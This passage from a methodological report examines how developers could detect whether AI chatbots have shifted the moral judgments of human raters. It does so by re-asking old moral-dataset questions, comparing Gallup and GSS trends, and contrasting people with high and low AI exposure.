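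### What the old collections contain

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote and labeled, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 10,000 pairs of actions that workers compared. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality.

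The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgments, to train Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts. They drew on datasets including Social Chemistry, Scruples and ETHICS.

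| Collection | Question | Who answered, and when | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Whom should the car spare? | Website visitors worldwide, from 2016 | Individual choices, and background details for players who gave them |
| Social Chemistry 101 | How does this rule judge the act, and how many people would agree? | 137 US crowd workers, November 2019 to May 2020 | Individual answers, with demographics available from the creators |
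| Scruples anecdotes | Who is in the wrong? | Reddit users, November 2018 to April 2019 | Vote totals |
| Scruples pairs | Which action is less ethical? | Crowd workers, by August 2020 | Vote totals |
| ETHICS | Is this act clearly wrong? Is this excuse reasonable? (and others) | Mostly crowd workers in the US, Canada and Britain, spring 2020 | Final labels only |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Reworded questions from other datasets | The raters of those datasets | Combined labels |

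### Which could serve as a baseline

The Norm Bank is the easiest to rule out. Its compilers turned many entries into new question formats, so the text often isn't what the original raters read, and a developer would be better off using the source datasets. The Moral Machine has many individual answers, but its players chose to visit the site and were disproportionately young men. Choosing who dies in a crash is also very different from most rating work.

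Social Chemistry's moral label runs from "very bad" to "very good", but Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the verdict in the rule instead of giving their own. A worker given a rule against running a blender at 5am had to mark doing so as bad, even if they saw nothing wrong with it. Workers could express disagreement only by estimating what portion of people would agree with the rule. The dataset therefore mostly records workers' beliefs about what other people think, rather than their own moral views. A chatbot could also change workers' beliefs about what other people think.

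For most rules, only one worker gave these labels, but for 400 rules, 50 workers did. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used those 400 rules to compare people with AI models, and found that the workers' estimates agreed no better than chance (−0.032, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single old answer is therefore a very weak baseline, and only the 400 rules are worth repeating.

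For the Scruples pairs, workers gave their own views on which of two actions was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The format resembles the comparisons raters make in RLHF, but each pair has only five votes, or ten in the portions set aside for testing models. The voting on the Scruples anecdotes is harder to repeat, because the voters were Reddit users who could read one another's comments.

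ETHICS contains direct questions about right and wrong, but Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and discarded examples that raters disagreed on. For everyday morality, justice and duties, five crowd workers relabeled each crowdsourced example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. This filter can make moral judgments appear to have shifted even if they haven't.

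Suppose that 80% of all workers would call each act in a large set wrong. Five workers vote on each act, and it enters the dataset as "wrong" only if at least four of them call it wrong. The votes vary by chance, and among the acts that enter, an average of 89% of the votes are "wrong". Five new workers would average 80% on the same acts, so opinion would seem to have softened by 9 points although nobody had changed their mind. This is another case of regression to the mean. A developer could correct for it with the original votes, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw data.

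Some other datasets keep every annotator's labels. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) describes three, including one of news articles labeled by Americans whom researchers recruited to match the population in gender and politics. These annotators marked which moral values a text expressed, such as loyalty or fairness, but not whether anyone had acted rightly. For judgments like those of paid raters, the Scruples pairs are probably the best starting point.

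### How to repeat the questions

1. Choose the anchor items before seeing any new answers. Picking items because the old vote was lopsided or evenly split invites regression to the mean. Where a pair has ten votes, the developer can randomly set aside five for choosing items and use the other five as the baseline.
2. Reproduce the original wording, scale, order and instructions. This can take some detective work. The ETHICS paper reproduces its collection forms, but Forbes and colleagues continuously updated their instructions, so workers in November 2019 and May 2020 saw different versions.
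3. Recruit a comparable pool, and repeat any entry test. Lourie and colleagues vetted workers partly by how well they agreed with others, which probably screened out some people with unusual moral views.
4. Mix in new, unpublished items on similar subjects. They have no baseline, but they can show whether today's raters treat famous old items differently from fresh ones.
5. Compare the answers item by item, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

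The third step is difficult because Social Chemistry, Scruples and ETHICS all recruited raters through MTurk, where Xu and Malkin found widespread signs of AI use. A developer who returns to MTurk may collect chatbot answers, but recruiting elsewhere brings in different people, which can also change the labels. When Hendrycks and colleagues had workers in India relabel the short everyday-morality examples in ETHICS, the majority matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. A developer who made the same switch of country might therefore see about 6% of labels change without any AI influence, though the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms.

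Differences within one country also matter. In Social Chemistry, women and city dwellers gave higher estimates of how many people would agree with a judgment. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of raters only if the old dataset records who its raters were. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, urges dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, background information, and details such as completion times. Developers who keep these records now will have a better baseline for later comparisons.

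Small numbers of votes can also make the fifth step misleading. Suppose that in both 2020 and 2026, 70% of workers consider one action in a pair less ethical. If five workers vote each year, the majority verdict will differ between the years 27% of the time by chance. Counting changed verdicts would therefore greatly exaggerate moral change. The developer should instead compare vote shares and look for patterns across groups of related items.

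### Re-annotations since 2022

Researchers have gone back to these datasets since ChatGPT's release, but not to measure AI's influence on raters. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people judge 500 ETHICS items again and give reasons. Three people from a pool of five, with a broadly Central European background, judged each item. The researchers compared these judgments with those of AI models and reported no comparison with the 2020 labels. Such a comparison would be weak evidence about AI's influence anyway, because the pool of raters, the instructions and the mix of items had all changed.

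Their results do suggest that asking raters for reasons as well as verdicts would improve the method. In one item, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while the models called it morally wrong. A rater could adopt a chatbot's reasons and still give the same verdict as before, and re-rating alone would miss that. However, ETHICS has no reasons from 2020 to compare the new ones with.

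In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four annotators to rate 100 Social Chemistry situations on a new seven-point scale. The annotators' average ratings ranged from 3.55 to 4.07, so with only four annotators, replacing one could look like a shift in opinion. They also rated versions of the situations that began with phrases such as "Feeling remorse". Adding a negative emotion raised one annotator's average by 0.85 points and lowered another's by 0.26, which is a good reason to copy the original wording exactly. The study did not test whether AI had influenced its annotators.

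### How a new instruction can look like moral change

Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to set aside law and etiquette unless they were directly relevant. Suppose a developer has the blender example rated again in 2026, adding a similar rule and this time asking raters for their own view, and 52% say it is wrong to run a blender at 5am. In 2020, 35 of 50 workers (70%) said so, so raters would seem to have become 18 points more lenient.

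To find out how much of this comes from the instructions, the developer randomly divides 800 of today's raters in half. One half gets the new instructions, and the other gets the 2020 instructions.

| Raters | Instructions | Call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 workers in 2020 | Original | 70% |
| 400 raters in 2026 | Original | 64% |
| 400 raters in 2026 | New | 52% |

The difference in instructions accounts for 12 of the 18 points, presumably because some raters consider using the blender rude but not immoral. The other 6 points of the shift remain when the question is the same.

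The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The 6-point difference is less certain, with a standard error of 6.9 points, because the 2020 figure comes from only 50 people. Hiring more raters today would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. Averaging over many items would help more, but it would not remove a bias that the raters brought to all of them. In Social Chemistry, the same 100 people supplied all the answers on the 400 rules, and if they happened to be a strict group, they were probably strict about many of the rules.

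### When old questions age

The meaning of a question can change even if its wording doesn't. Social Chemistry gives "It's okay to have an abortion" as its example of a belief that about half of people hold. It also asks workers how legal an act is where they live. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which changed the correct answer to the legal question in many states. Some workers' moral answers may have changed too, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

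The baseline answers can also come from an unusual period. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their examples in spring 2020, and Forbes and colleagues collected the last part of theirs at the same time. COVID-19 was spreading, and visiting a grandparent or going to a crowded party could seem reckless. If raters judge such things more leniently now, they may just have returned to their 2019 views. A developer should remove items tied to such events before collecting new answers, because removing them afterward makes it tempting to drop inconvenient results.

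Publication creates a different problem. These datasets have been online for years, and an AI model may have memorized some items along with their labels. If raters consult that model, it could repeat the old answers to them and hide a real change. Suppose the share of people who call an act wrong has fallen from 70% to 60%. If 20% of raters ask a chatbot, and it always repeats the published label "wrong", the developer will measure

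$$0.8\times 60\% + 0.2\times 100\% = 68\%.$$

A 10-point change would look like a 2-point change.

A developer can expose some of this copying by editing the old items and keeping the new versions private. The edits can resemble those already in ETHICS, which contains groups of near-identical sentences with opposite labels. For example, it labels expecting a boyfriend to take you to dinner as reasonable if it's your anniversary, but not if his brother has died. A rater who relays a memorized label may give the old verdict on the edited version. If a chatbot's answer accounts for the edit, though, the test won't detect a rater who copies it, so a supervised session without AI is a stronger check.

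AI may have influenced moral judgments even before ChatGPT. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which appeared seven months before ChatGPT's release, 186 crowd workers wrote moral rules about replies to prompts. The corpus used two earlier chatbots, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, so these workers were already reading and judging AI text. The Reddit users who voted on the Scruples anecdotes saw posts and comments in an order chosen by ranking software. If algorithms had already shifted moral judgments by 2020, a comparison between 2020 and 2026 would detect only later changes.

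### Accepting sacrifice, generation by generation

Moral judgments were changing before chatbots. In *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) found that older people were less willing than younger ones to accept harming some people to save others. When a panel judged several of the same dilemmas again after eight years, its answers had not changed overall. But a more recent sample was more accepting than an earlier sample of the same age.

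Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that younger generations increasingly favor the sacrifice. If so, a rater pool would become more accepting of it as younger generations replaced older ones. Matching the new pool to the old one by age would not remove this effect, because a 30-year-old in 2026 was born ten years later than a 30-year-old in 2016.

Their three comparisons also fit a different explanation. People might become less accepting as they age while society as a whole becomes more accepting. The table uses an invented effect of 5 points per eight years for each explanation.

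| Comparison | Later generations are more accepting | Aging lowers acceptance while the times raise it |
|---|---|---|
| People eight years older, on the same date | −5 | −5 |
| The same people, eight years later | 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| New people of the same age, eight years later | +5 | +5 |

The columns match because a person's age and the date determine their birth year, so no comparison can vary one of the three without varying at least one of the others. The generational explanation is simpler, since the alternative needs two effects that happen to cancel out. The choice between them matters little to a developer because, under either one, raters of a given age would have become more accepting of sacrifice even without chatbots, and a developer who compared old answers with new ones could mistake this change for AI influence.

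### Why two dates are not enough

Suppose 50% of raters approved of a sacrifice in 2020 and 58% of a similar pool approve in 2026. Even if the re-rating matched the original pool and procedure exactly, the 8-point rise could come from AI, from changes that would have happened without AI, or from both.

Earlier measurements help estimate how much approval would have changed without AI. If approval was 44% in 2016 and 47% in 2018, it was rising by 1.5 points a year and at that rate would have reached 59% by 2026. The observed 58% would then be no evidence that AI raised approval. If approval was 50% in 2016, 2018 and 2020, something after 2020 probably caused the rise, and AI would be one candidate.

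This kind of projection is less precise than the surveys it is based on. If each early survey has a standard error of 2 points, the projected figure for 2026 has a standard error of 5.8 points, because a small error in the slope grows over six years. Adding a survey from early 2022 would reduce that standard error to 3.3 points, since it lengthens the record and shortens the projection. It would also show whether approval had already jumped by then, in which case ChatGPT could not have caused the jump.

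Even a well-measured trend can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war or a change in the law. The old datasets also rarely show a trend, because most contain answers collected only once. A developer who needs repeated measurements over many years has to use national polls.

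## Long-running surveys of moral opinion

For the best national polls, pollsters have asked the public the same moral questions for decades and rarely changed the wording, so the results show where opinion was heading before ChatGPT. These polls use probability samples, in which pollsters select people at random from the whole population instead of relying on volunteers. They cover the general public and not raters, so a developer can only use them for comparison.

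### Gallup's moral series

Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has telephoned American adults for its Values and Beliefs poll. An interviewer reads a list of behaviors in random order, and people say whether they personally find each one morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they think it should be legal.

For two decades, most answers grew more permissive. In Gallup's (2023) yearly figures, acceptance of divorce rose from 59% in 2001 to 81% in 2022, and acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% to 71%.

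On many items, this rise has since stopped or reversed. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in May 2026, 83% of Americans found birth control acceptable and 58% found having a baby outside marriage acceptable. These figures had fallen by seven and nine points in a year, according to Arnold's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026). Acceptance of gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals also fell. Most of the behaviors are still more widely accepted than they were 25 years ago.

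The timing of a drop in one survey item seems to implicate AI. Gallup (2026) shows acceptance of gay or lesbian relations falling from 71% in May 2022 to 64% in May 2023, the first poll after ChatGPT's release. Acceptance stayed at 64% for two more years and then fell to 62%.

### Projecting the earlier trend

Interrupted time series analysis measures how far a series departs, after some event, from the path it was on before. In its usual form, the outcome at time $t$ is

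$$y_t = a + bt + c\,D_t + d\,D_t\,(t-t_0) + e_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. The first two terms describe the old trend. The number $c$ is the sudden jump at the time of the event, $t_0$, and $d$ is the change in slope from then on. Chance variation makes up the rest, $e_t$.

Gallup has run only four of these polls since ChatGPT's release, so it is simpler to extend the earlier trend and see how far the latest poll falls from it. The table does this using a straight line fitted to Gallup's results from 2013 to 2022.

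| Morally acceptable | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 | Projected for 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% | 70% | 58% | 73% | −15 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 71% | 64% | 62% | 75% | −13 |
| Birth control | 92% | 88% | 83% | 92% | −9 |
| Abortion | 52% | 52% | 49% | 50% | −1 |
| The death penalty | 55% | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0 |

The first three gaps are too large to be due to chance. For gay or lesbian relations, the earlier polls stayed so close to their trend line that, had the trend continued, the 2026 figure would probably have been between 69% and 81%. Acceptance of the death penalty, by contrast, was already falling before ChatGPT, and its record low of 52% matches the earlier trend.

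A straight line can't continue forever, though. The line for divorce would pass 100% in 2036. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations may have been about to level off anyway. If it had leveled off at its 2018 to 2022 average of 67%, the gap in 2026 would be 5 points instead of 13.

The timing also fits an AI effect less well than it first appears. ChatGPT was not released until more than halfway through the year between the May 2022 and May 2023 polls. If a fifth of adults had tried it by the second poll and it affected nobody else, acceptance among those who had tried it would have had to fall by 35 points to produce a 7-point fall overall. Acceptance then hardly moved for three years while chatbots spread. By contrast, acceptance of having a baby outside marriage was still on its earlier trend in 2023 and was 5 points below it in 2025, before falling sharply in 2026. This timing fits growing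 AI use better, but it also fits anything else that changed in 2025.

### Falls before chatbots, and other causes

A placebo test runs the same analysis on a date when AI could have had no effect. In 2019, Gallup reported that acceptance of wearing fur had dropped seven points in a year, to a record low of 53%. A line fitted to the previous ten polls would have predicted 59%, with a likely range of 54% to 64%. Because the result was below that range, an analyst testing for the effect of some event in late 2018 would have found an apparent effect. By 2022, acceptance of fur was back at 60%. Acceptance of cloning animals also fell nine points in 2019, and acceptance of divorce fell eight points in 2009 and recovered almost completely a year later.

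Singling out fur because its acceptance fell so far makes a false alarm more likely, but so does singling out gay or lesbian relations from about 20 items after seeing the 2023 results. The five falls in 2026 are also not five separate pieces of evidence, because Gallup asked each question of about 750 of the same 1,001 people. If that sample happened to include too many strict people, acceptance of many behaviors would drop together.

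Political events can move moral answers quickly. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, a draft of the Supreme Court's abortion ruling leaked, and Gallup then found for the first time that a majority called abortion morally acceptable. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports a larger swing. The share of Republicans who said the country's moral values were getting worse fell from 97% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, and then rose to 67% a year later. This question is about the state of the nation rather than a particular act, so politics probably affects it more than the others.

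Gallup hasn't explained the recent falls in acceptance. Michael New, a social researcher, told The Washington Times (2026) that the growing prominence of transgender issues and rising church attendance among young adults might have contributed, but admitted that the cause was hard to identify.

Democrats, Republicans and independents also changed their views on different items between 2025 and 2026. Among independents, acceptance of divorce fell 14 points, and acceptance of gambling and of having a baby outside marriage each fell 13. Democrats became less accepting of cloning animals, changing one's gender and polygamy. Among Republicans, acceptance of sex between teenagers fell 15 points, but acceptance of divorce rose 12. If AI were pushing everyone the same way, the three groups should have changed more similarly. AI might affect each group differently, but almost any pattern of results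 would fit that explanation.

Some of these party differences may be composition effects. If Republicans who disapprove of divorce started calling themselves independents, acceptance would rise among Republicans and fall among independents even if no one changed their mind. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* shows that independents' share of adults grew by only two points between 2024 and 2025, so such switching probably explains only part of the gap. Chance explains some too, because each party's figure is based on a few hundred interviews at most.

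Gallup has also changed some of its methods. In January 2024, it moved its telephone interviewing to an outside company. Gallup first ran the two operations side by side for three months and found no significant difference on most questions, but warned that small differences between call centers could still affect some results. Its 2026 poll also adjusts the sample to match recent estimates of how many people support each party, a step the 2023 poll's description doesn't mention. Gallup had once argued against such adjustments, partly because people do change parties.

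Another survey finding shows why it matters when a change began. *Americans' Moral Standards Have Become More Definitive* (Survey Center on American Life, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who believe there are clear standards of right and wrong rose from a third just over a decade ago to 44% in 2024. The share who think right and wrong depend on the situation fell from 64% to 55%. Two dates are not enough to tell when the rise began, but if it was steady, most of it happened before ChatGPT was released.

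The belief is also more common among conservatives (63%) than liberals (26%). For a change in the political mix to produce the whole 11-point rise, conservatives would have had to replace liberals in about 30% of the population. That is implausible for a country over a decade, but a rater pool could change that much in a month if the developer switched suppliers.

### Age, date and generation

Young and old Americans differ greatly on some of Gallup's questions. In 2026, 81% of people aged 18 to 34 accepted gay or lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those 55 and older. Such gaps may arise because people grow stricter as they age (an age effect) or because each generation keeps the views it formed when young (a cohort effect). Events can also shift everyone's views at once (a period effect). If AI began to influence moral views in late 2022, that would be a period effect, but it could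 look like a cohort effect if it mainly reached the young.

As with the studies of sacrificial dilemmas, no survey can fully separate the effects of age, survey date and birth year, because a person's age and the survey date determine their birth year. Larger samples wouldn't help, because rival explanations can predict the same answer from every person in every year.

This problem applies to steady trends but not to sudden turns, because people age one year at a time and generations replace one another slowly. Suppose that each year, new adults replace 2% of the population and are 33 points more accepting than the people they replace. Average acceptance would rise by about 0.7 points a year, which could account for around half of the earlier rise in acceptance of gay or lesbian relations, but not for a 7-point fall in one year. An analyst can therefore rule out aging and generational change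 as the main reason for an abrupt turn, but may still not know which event caused it.

### How far users would have to move

A national poll can also miss a real effect of AI, because it averages users with everyone else. Gallup's margin of error for its full sample is 4 points either way. For the difference between two such polls, the margin is

$$\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

If 49% of adults use chatbots and the rest are unaffected, the figure among users would have to change by $5.7/0.49$, or about 11.6 points, to shift the national figure by 5.7 points.

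Even this estimate is optimistic for a single moral question, because only about 750 people answered each one in 2026, which gave a margin of error of 5 points. A difference between two such polls must be about 7.1 points to be statistically significant, which would require users to move 14.4 points. A true change of that size would reach significance only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, users would have to move about 21 points.

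Few of the effects in the persuasion experiments were that large, and ordinary chatbots don't always argue for the same side. If 49% of adults used the chatbot from the earlier trolley calculation, its 4.3-point effect would raise national approval by only 2.1 points, far too little to detect by comparing two polls.

Averaging four polls on each side of ChatGPT's release lowers the detectable change for an item to about 3.5 points, or 7.2 among users. But the midpoints of the two periods are then four years apart. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations was already rising by 1.3 points a year, and at that rate it would rise about 5 points over four years even if AI had no effect. The analyst has to subtract such a trend, and uncertainty about its slope cancels much of the precision gained by averaging.

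The assumption that AI affects only chatbot users is also doubtful. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% of American adults sometimes read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. If AI moved chatbot users by 8 points and everyone else by 4, the national figure would move by about 6 points, which would be easier to detect in a poll than the 4-point shift expected if only users moved.

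### The General Social Survey and the World Values Survey

The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American opinion since 1972, but its methods changed shortly before ChatGPT appeared. According to the GSS's *What's New in 2024*, interviewers met people face to face until 2018. The survey moved online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 and 2024 people could answer in person, online or, if necessary, by phone. The survey's staff ask researchers to state that any changes since 2021 may be due to the new methods.

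Caution about comparing results collected by different survey methods seems justified. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares 143 attitude questions in the 2022 and 2024 waves with results from 2016 to 2018. Answers given in person or by phone were closer to the old results on 70% of the questions, and web answers on 30%. The pattern remained after adjusting for differences in who chose each method. If more people answer online, some averages will therefore change even if opinion doesn't. NORC, the research organization that runs the General Social Survey, reports in *America's Social Mirror* (2025) that estimates did not differ by whether people were first offered a web survey or an interview. But NORC was testing the order of the offers, and people in both groups could end up using either method.

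The 2024 wave included new questions about AI, but they are of little use for measuring exposure. The ISSP, an international group of survey researchers, wrote *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) for use in many countries. It covers worry about AI taking jobs and comfort with robot surgeons and driverless cars, but not how often people use AI. An analyst could compare people who are online all day with people who never go online, but these groups differ in far more than their contact with chatbots. NORC is collecting responses for another wave, according to its *Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!* (2026). The new wave will extend the record but won't undo the change of method.

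The World Values Survey covers many more countries, at longer intervals. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the European Values Study notes that the final release added data from India in 2023. Nearly all of the wave's data therefore predates widespread chatbot use. The eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page lists 2024 to 2026 as the planned period. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, gives 2026 as the due date for the British part.

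Most countries will thus have one measurement from before chatbots and one from after, often with the pandemic in between. Earlier waves, which go back to 1981, can help establish a trend, but the gaps of several years between waves make it hard to tell when the trend changed. Analysts could also check whether values changed more in countries where people use AI more. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes a 2026 survey that measures AI use in more than 140 countries. But countries with heavy AI use probably also tend to be richer and better educated, so their values might have been changing differently anyway.

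### Raters compared with the public

A developer can ask its own raters Gallup's questions every May and see whether their answers move with the public's or away from them. The wording and answer options must match Gallup's. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) describes a Pew survey that offered "not a moral issue" as a third option. For using contraceptives, 51% of people chose that option, so only 40% called it morally acceptable. Gallup records that answer only when people volunteer it, and about 90% of its respondents called birth control acceptable in the same year. The share who thought it wrong was nearly the same in both surveys. A developer who gave raters Pew's options and compared the result with Gallup's would find a 50-point difference caused by the answer options, not by moral disagreement.

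Small changes in wording can also affect responses. Until 2010, Gallup described polygamy as one husband having more than one wife. In 2011, it changed the description to a married person having more than one spouse, and acceptance rose from 7% to 11%.

Raters will probably answer on a screen, while Gallup's respondents talk to an interviewer. Gallup has tested its monthly surveys by phone and web since 2021 and found that switching to the web could alter the results for many questions. The developer should therefore compare how much each group has changed, rather than how accepting each group is, so that any constant difference between phone and web answers cancels out.

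Let $A$ be the change that AI caused in a group and $O$ the group's organic change. The difference between the raters' change and the public's is

$$(A_{\text{raters}} - A_{\text{public}}) + (O_{\text{raters}} - O_{\text{public}}).$$

Suppose the raters' acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 75% to 66% while the public's fell from 67% to 58%. Both fell nine points, so the difference between the two changes is zero. It would be zero whether AI had no effect on anyone or caused the entire fall in both groups. A matching fall therefore doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because the public has been using chatbots and reading AI summaries too. It does make some explanations less likely, such as a new set of rating instructions that only the raters saw.

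If the raters fell 15 points while the public fell nine, AI might have affected raters more, perhaps because they read its answers all day. But their organic change might have been larger, because raters are often younger than the public or from other countries, and a developer may have hired different people since the last poll. Gallup publishes some results by age, education and party, so the developer can at least compare young American raters with young Americans. One adjustment for age won't suit every question. In Evans and Corichi's figures, adults under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call pornography wrong (45% against 67%), but more likely to call it wrong to be extremely rich (33% against 10%).

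The public survey also limits how precise the comparison can be. The change in one Gallup item between two years has a margin of error of about 7 points, so even with a million raters, the developer couldn't be confident that a 6-point difference between the raters' change and the public's was real. Combining several items or years would help. But the developer needs a comparison group that has had much less contact with AI than the public has to find out how much of a shift shared by raters and the public comes from AI.

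## Comparing people with much and little AI exposure

Raters who use a lot of AI can be compared with people who use hardly any. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the light users' answers suggest how the heavy users' answers would have changed without AI. But people mostly choose how much AI they use, and their reasons can be connected to their moral views.

### Who could join a low-exposure panel

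Many people still don't use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of American adults used them in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though Pew worded the earlier question differently. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over and a smaller majority of those aged 50 to 64 never used chatbots, so most non-users are 50 or older. A developer could still find younger non-users to compare with its raters, because up to about four in ten adults under 50 didn't use chatbots.

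But these younger non-users would be unusual for their age. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use AI, and many others worried about privacy or accuracy. Someone who doesn't trust companies with personal data may also judge a company's lie more harshly.

Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a national panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart. Language model use was more common among men, younger people, Democratic-leaning people, people with degrees or higher incomes, and people who scored high on openness to new experiences. The gaps showed no sign of closing over the year, and many seemed to widen. A low-exposure panel may therefore become harder to match with heavy users over time.

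Exposure at work also counts. Someone who never uses a chatbot at home but ranks model answers for 30 hours a week has high exposure. A low-exposure panel would need to consist of raters who judge human-written text or people from outside the rating workforce.

### Moral outlook affects who asks

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, gives evidence that AI exposure is tied to moral outlook. The researchers asked 695 Americans on Prolific, in two samples, how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

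Religious participants mostly seemed to be people who ask for advice a lot. They also more often consulted the survey's 13 other sources, none of which was religious or an AI. After accounting for this habit, Zheng and colleagues could detect no connection between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first sample, but a smaller connection remained in the second. Each participant answered only once, so we can't tell from the surveys what caused what, but the correlation alone makes a simple comparison of heavy and light users unreliable.

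The direction of the bias could depend on how the developer defines exposure. Suppose religious raters judge sex outside marriage more strictly and Democratic-leaning raters judge it more leniently. If the developer measures how often raters ask chatbots for moral advice, the heavy users will tend to be religious and so look strict. If it measures total hours of use, the heavy users will tend to be Democrats and so look lenient. Both patterns could appear in the same pool of raters even if AI had not changed anyone's judgments.

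### Difference-in-differences

Comparing changes instead of levels cancels any constant gap between the groups, as it does when comparing raters with the public. Suppose a developer has measured how many raters approve of some act three times, at equal intervals, and that heavy users took up AI only after the second measurement.

| Group | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
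| Heavy users | 36% | 40% | 52% |
| Light users | 29% | 30% | 35% |

Between the second and third waves, approval rose by 12 points among heavy users and 5 among light users. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect is

$$(52-40)-(35-30)=7\text{ points}.$$

This assumes that heavy users' approval would have risen by the same 5 points as light users' anyway, from 40% to 45%. The assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount is called parallel trends. It allows heavy users to start out more approving than light users, but it fails if they were already changing faster for a reason other than AI exposure.

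Earlier waves help test the assumption. In the table, heavy users' approval rose by 4 points between the first two waves and light users' by 1, a difference of 3 points before AI arrived. If that difference had continued, 3 of the 7 points would have appeared without AI, leaving an estimated effect of 4 points.

A drift like this is easy to miss in a small panel. Suppose each group has 500 raters, and 15% of answers flip by chance between waves, as in the earlier panel calculation. The 3-point drift has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a standard test would not detect it, even though it could account for nearly half of the apparent effect. Subtracting the drift doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected estimate of 4 points has a standard error of about 4.2. Adding several waves from before the raters used AI would help much more than adding one.

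Even if heavy and light users' judgments had always changed in parallel, they might have diverged without AI. In Gallup's polls, Democrats and Republicans changed their views on different behaviors between 2025 and 2026. If 60% of heavy users and 45% of light users are Democrats, an event that shifts Democrats' views by 10 points and no one else's will shift the heavy group by 6 points and the light group by 4.5. The 1.5-point difference would look like an effect of AI. The developer could avoid this error by comparing heavy and light users within each party, but would have to know that party was the problem.

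### What adoption timing has revealed elsewhere

Economists have used this method to study how AI affects work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, such as accounting, teaching and journalism, and linked their answers to official employment records. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

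The Danish records go back to 2008 and cover every job each month, so the researchers could look up workers' earnings from long before anyone planned the study. Nobody keeps such records of moral judgments. The nearest equivalent is a rating company's archive of old labels, if the company kept the dates and a stable identifier for each rater.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work where employers did nothing to promote them, and almost twice that share had where employers had chatbot initiatives. Comparing employers could be useful for studying raters too. If one staffing company gives its raters a chatbot and another doesn't, the raters' private moral doubts probably had little to do with the decision. But the two companies may still recruit different kinds of people or give them different instructions.

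In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied Comscore's browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Because people might adopt ChatGPT as a result of other changes in their lives, they used each household's browsing in 2021 to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to it, instead of simply comparing adopters with non-adopters. This prediction was their instrument, meaning something that affects adoption and is assumed to affect the outcome only through adoption. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points.

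That assumption would be harder to defend for moral judgments. A household that spent 2021 doing homework and applying for jobs probably included young people who were about to leave home, make new friends and change some of their views with or without AI.

### Bans, outages and late arrivals

Governments and companies sometimes decide who gets AI and when, which avoids some of the problems with comparing people who chose for themselves. Nobody appears to have used a chatbot ban or outage to study moral attitudes, but researchers have used such events to study other outcomes.

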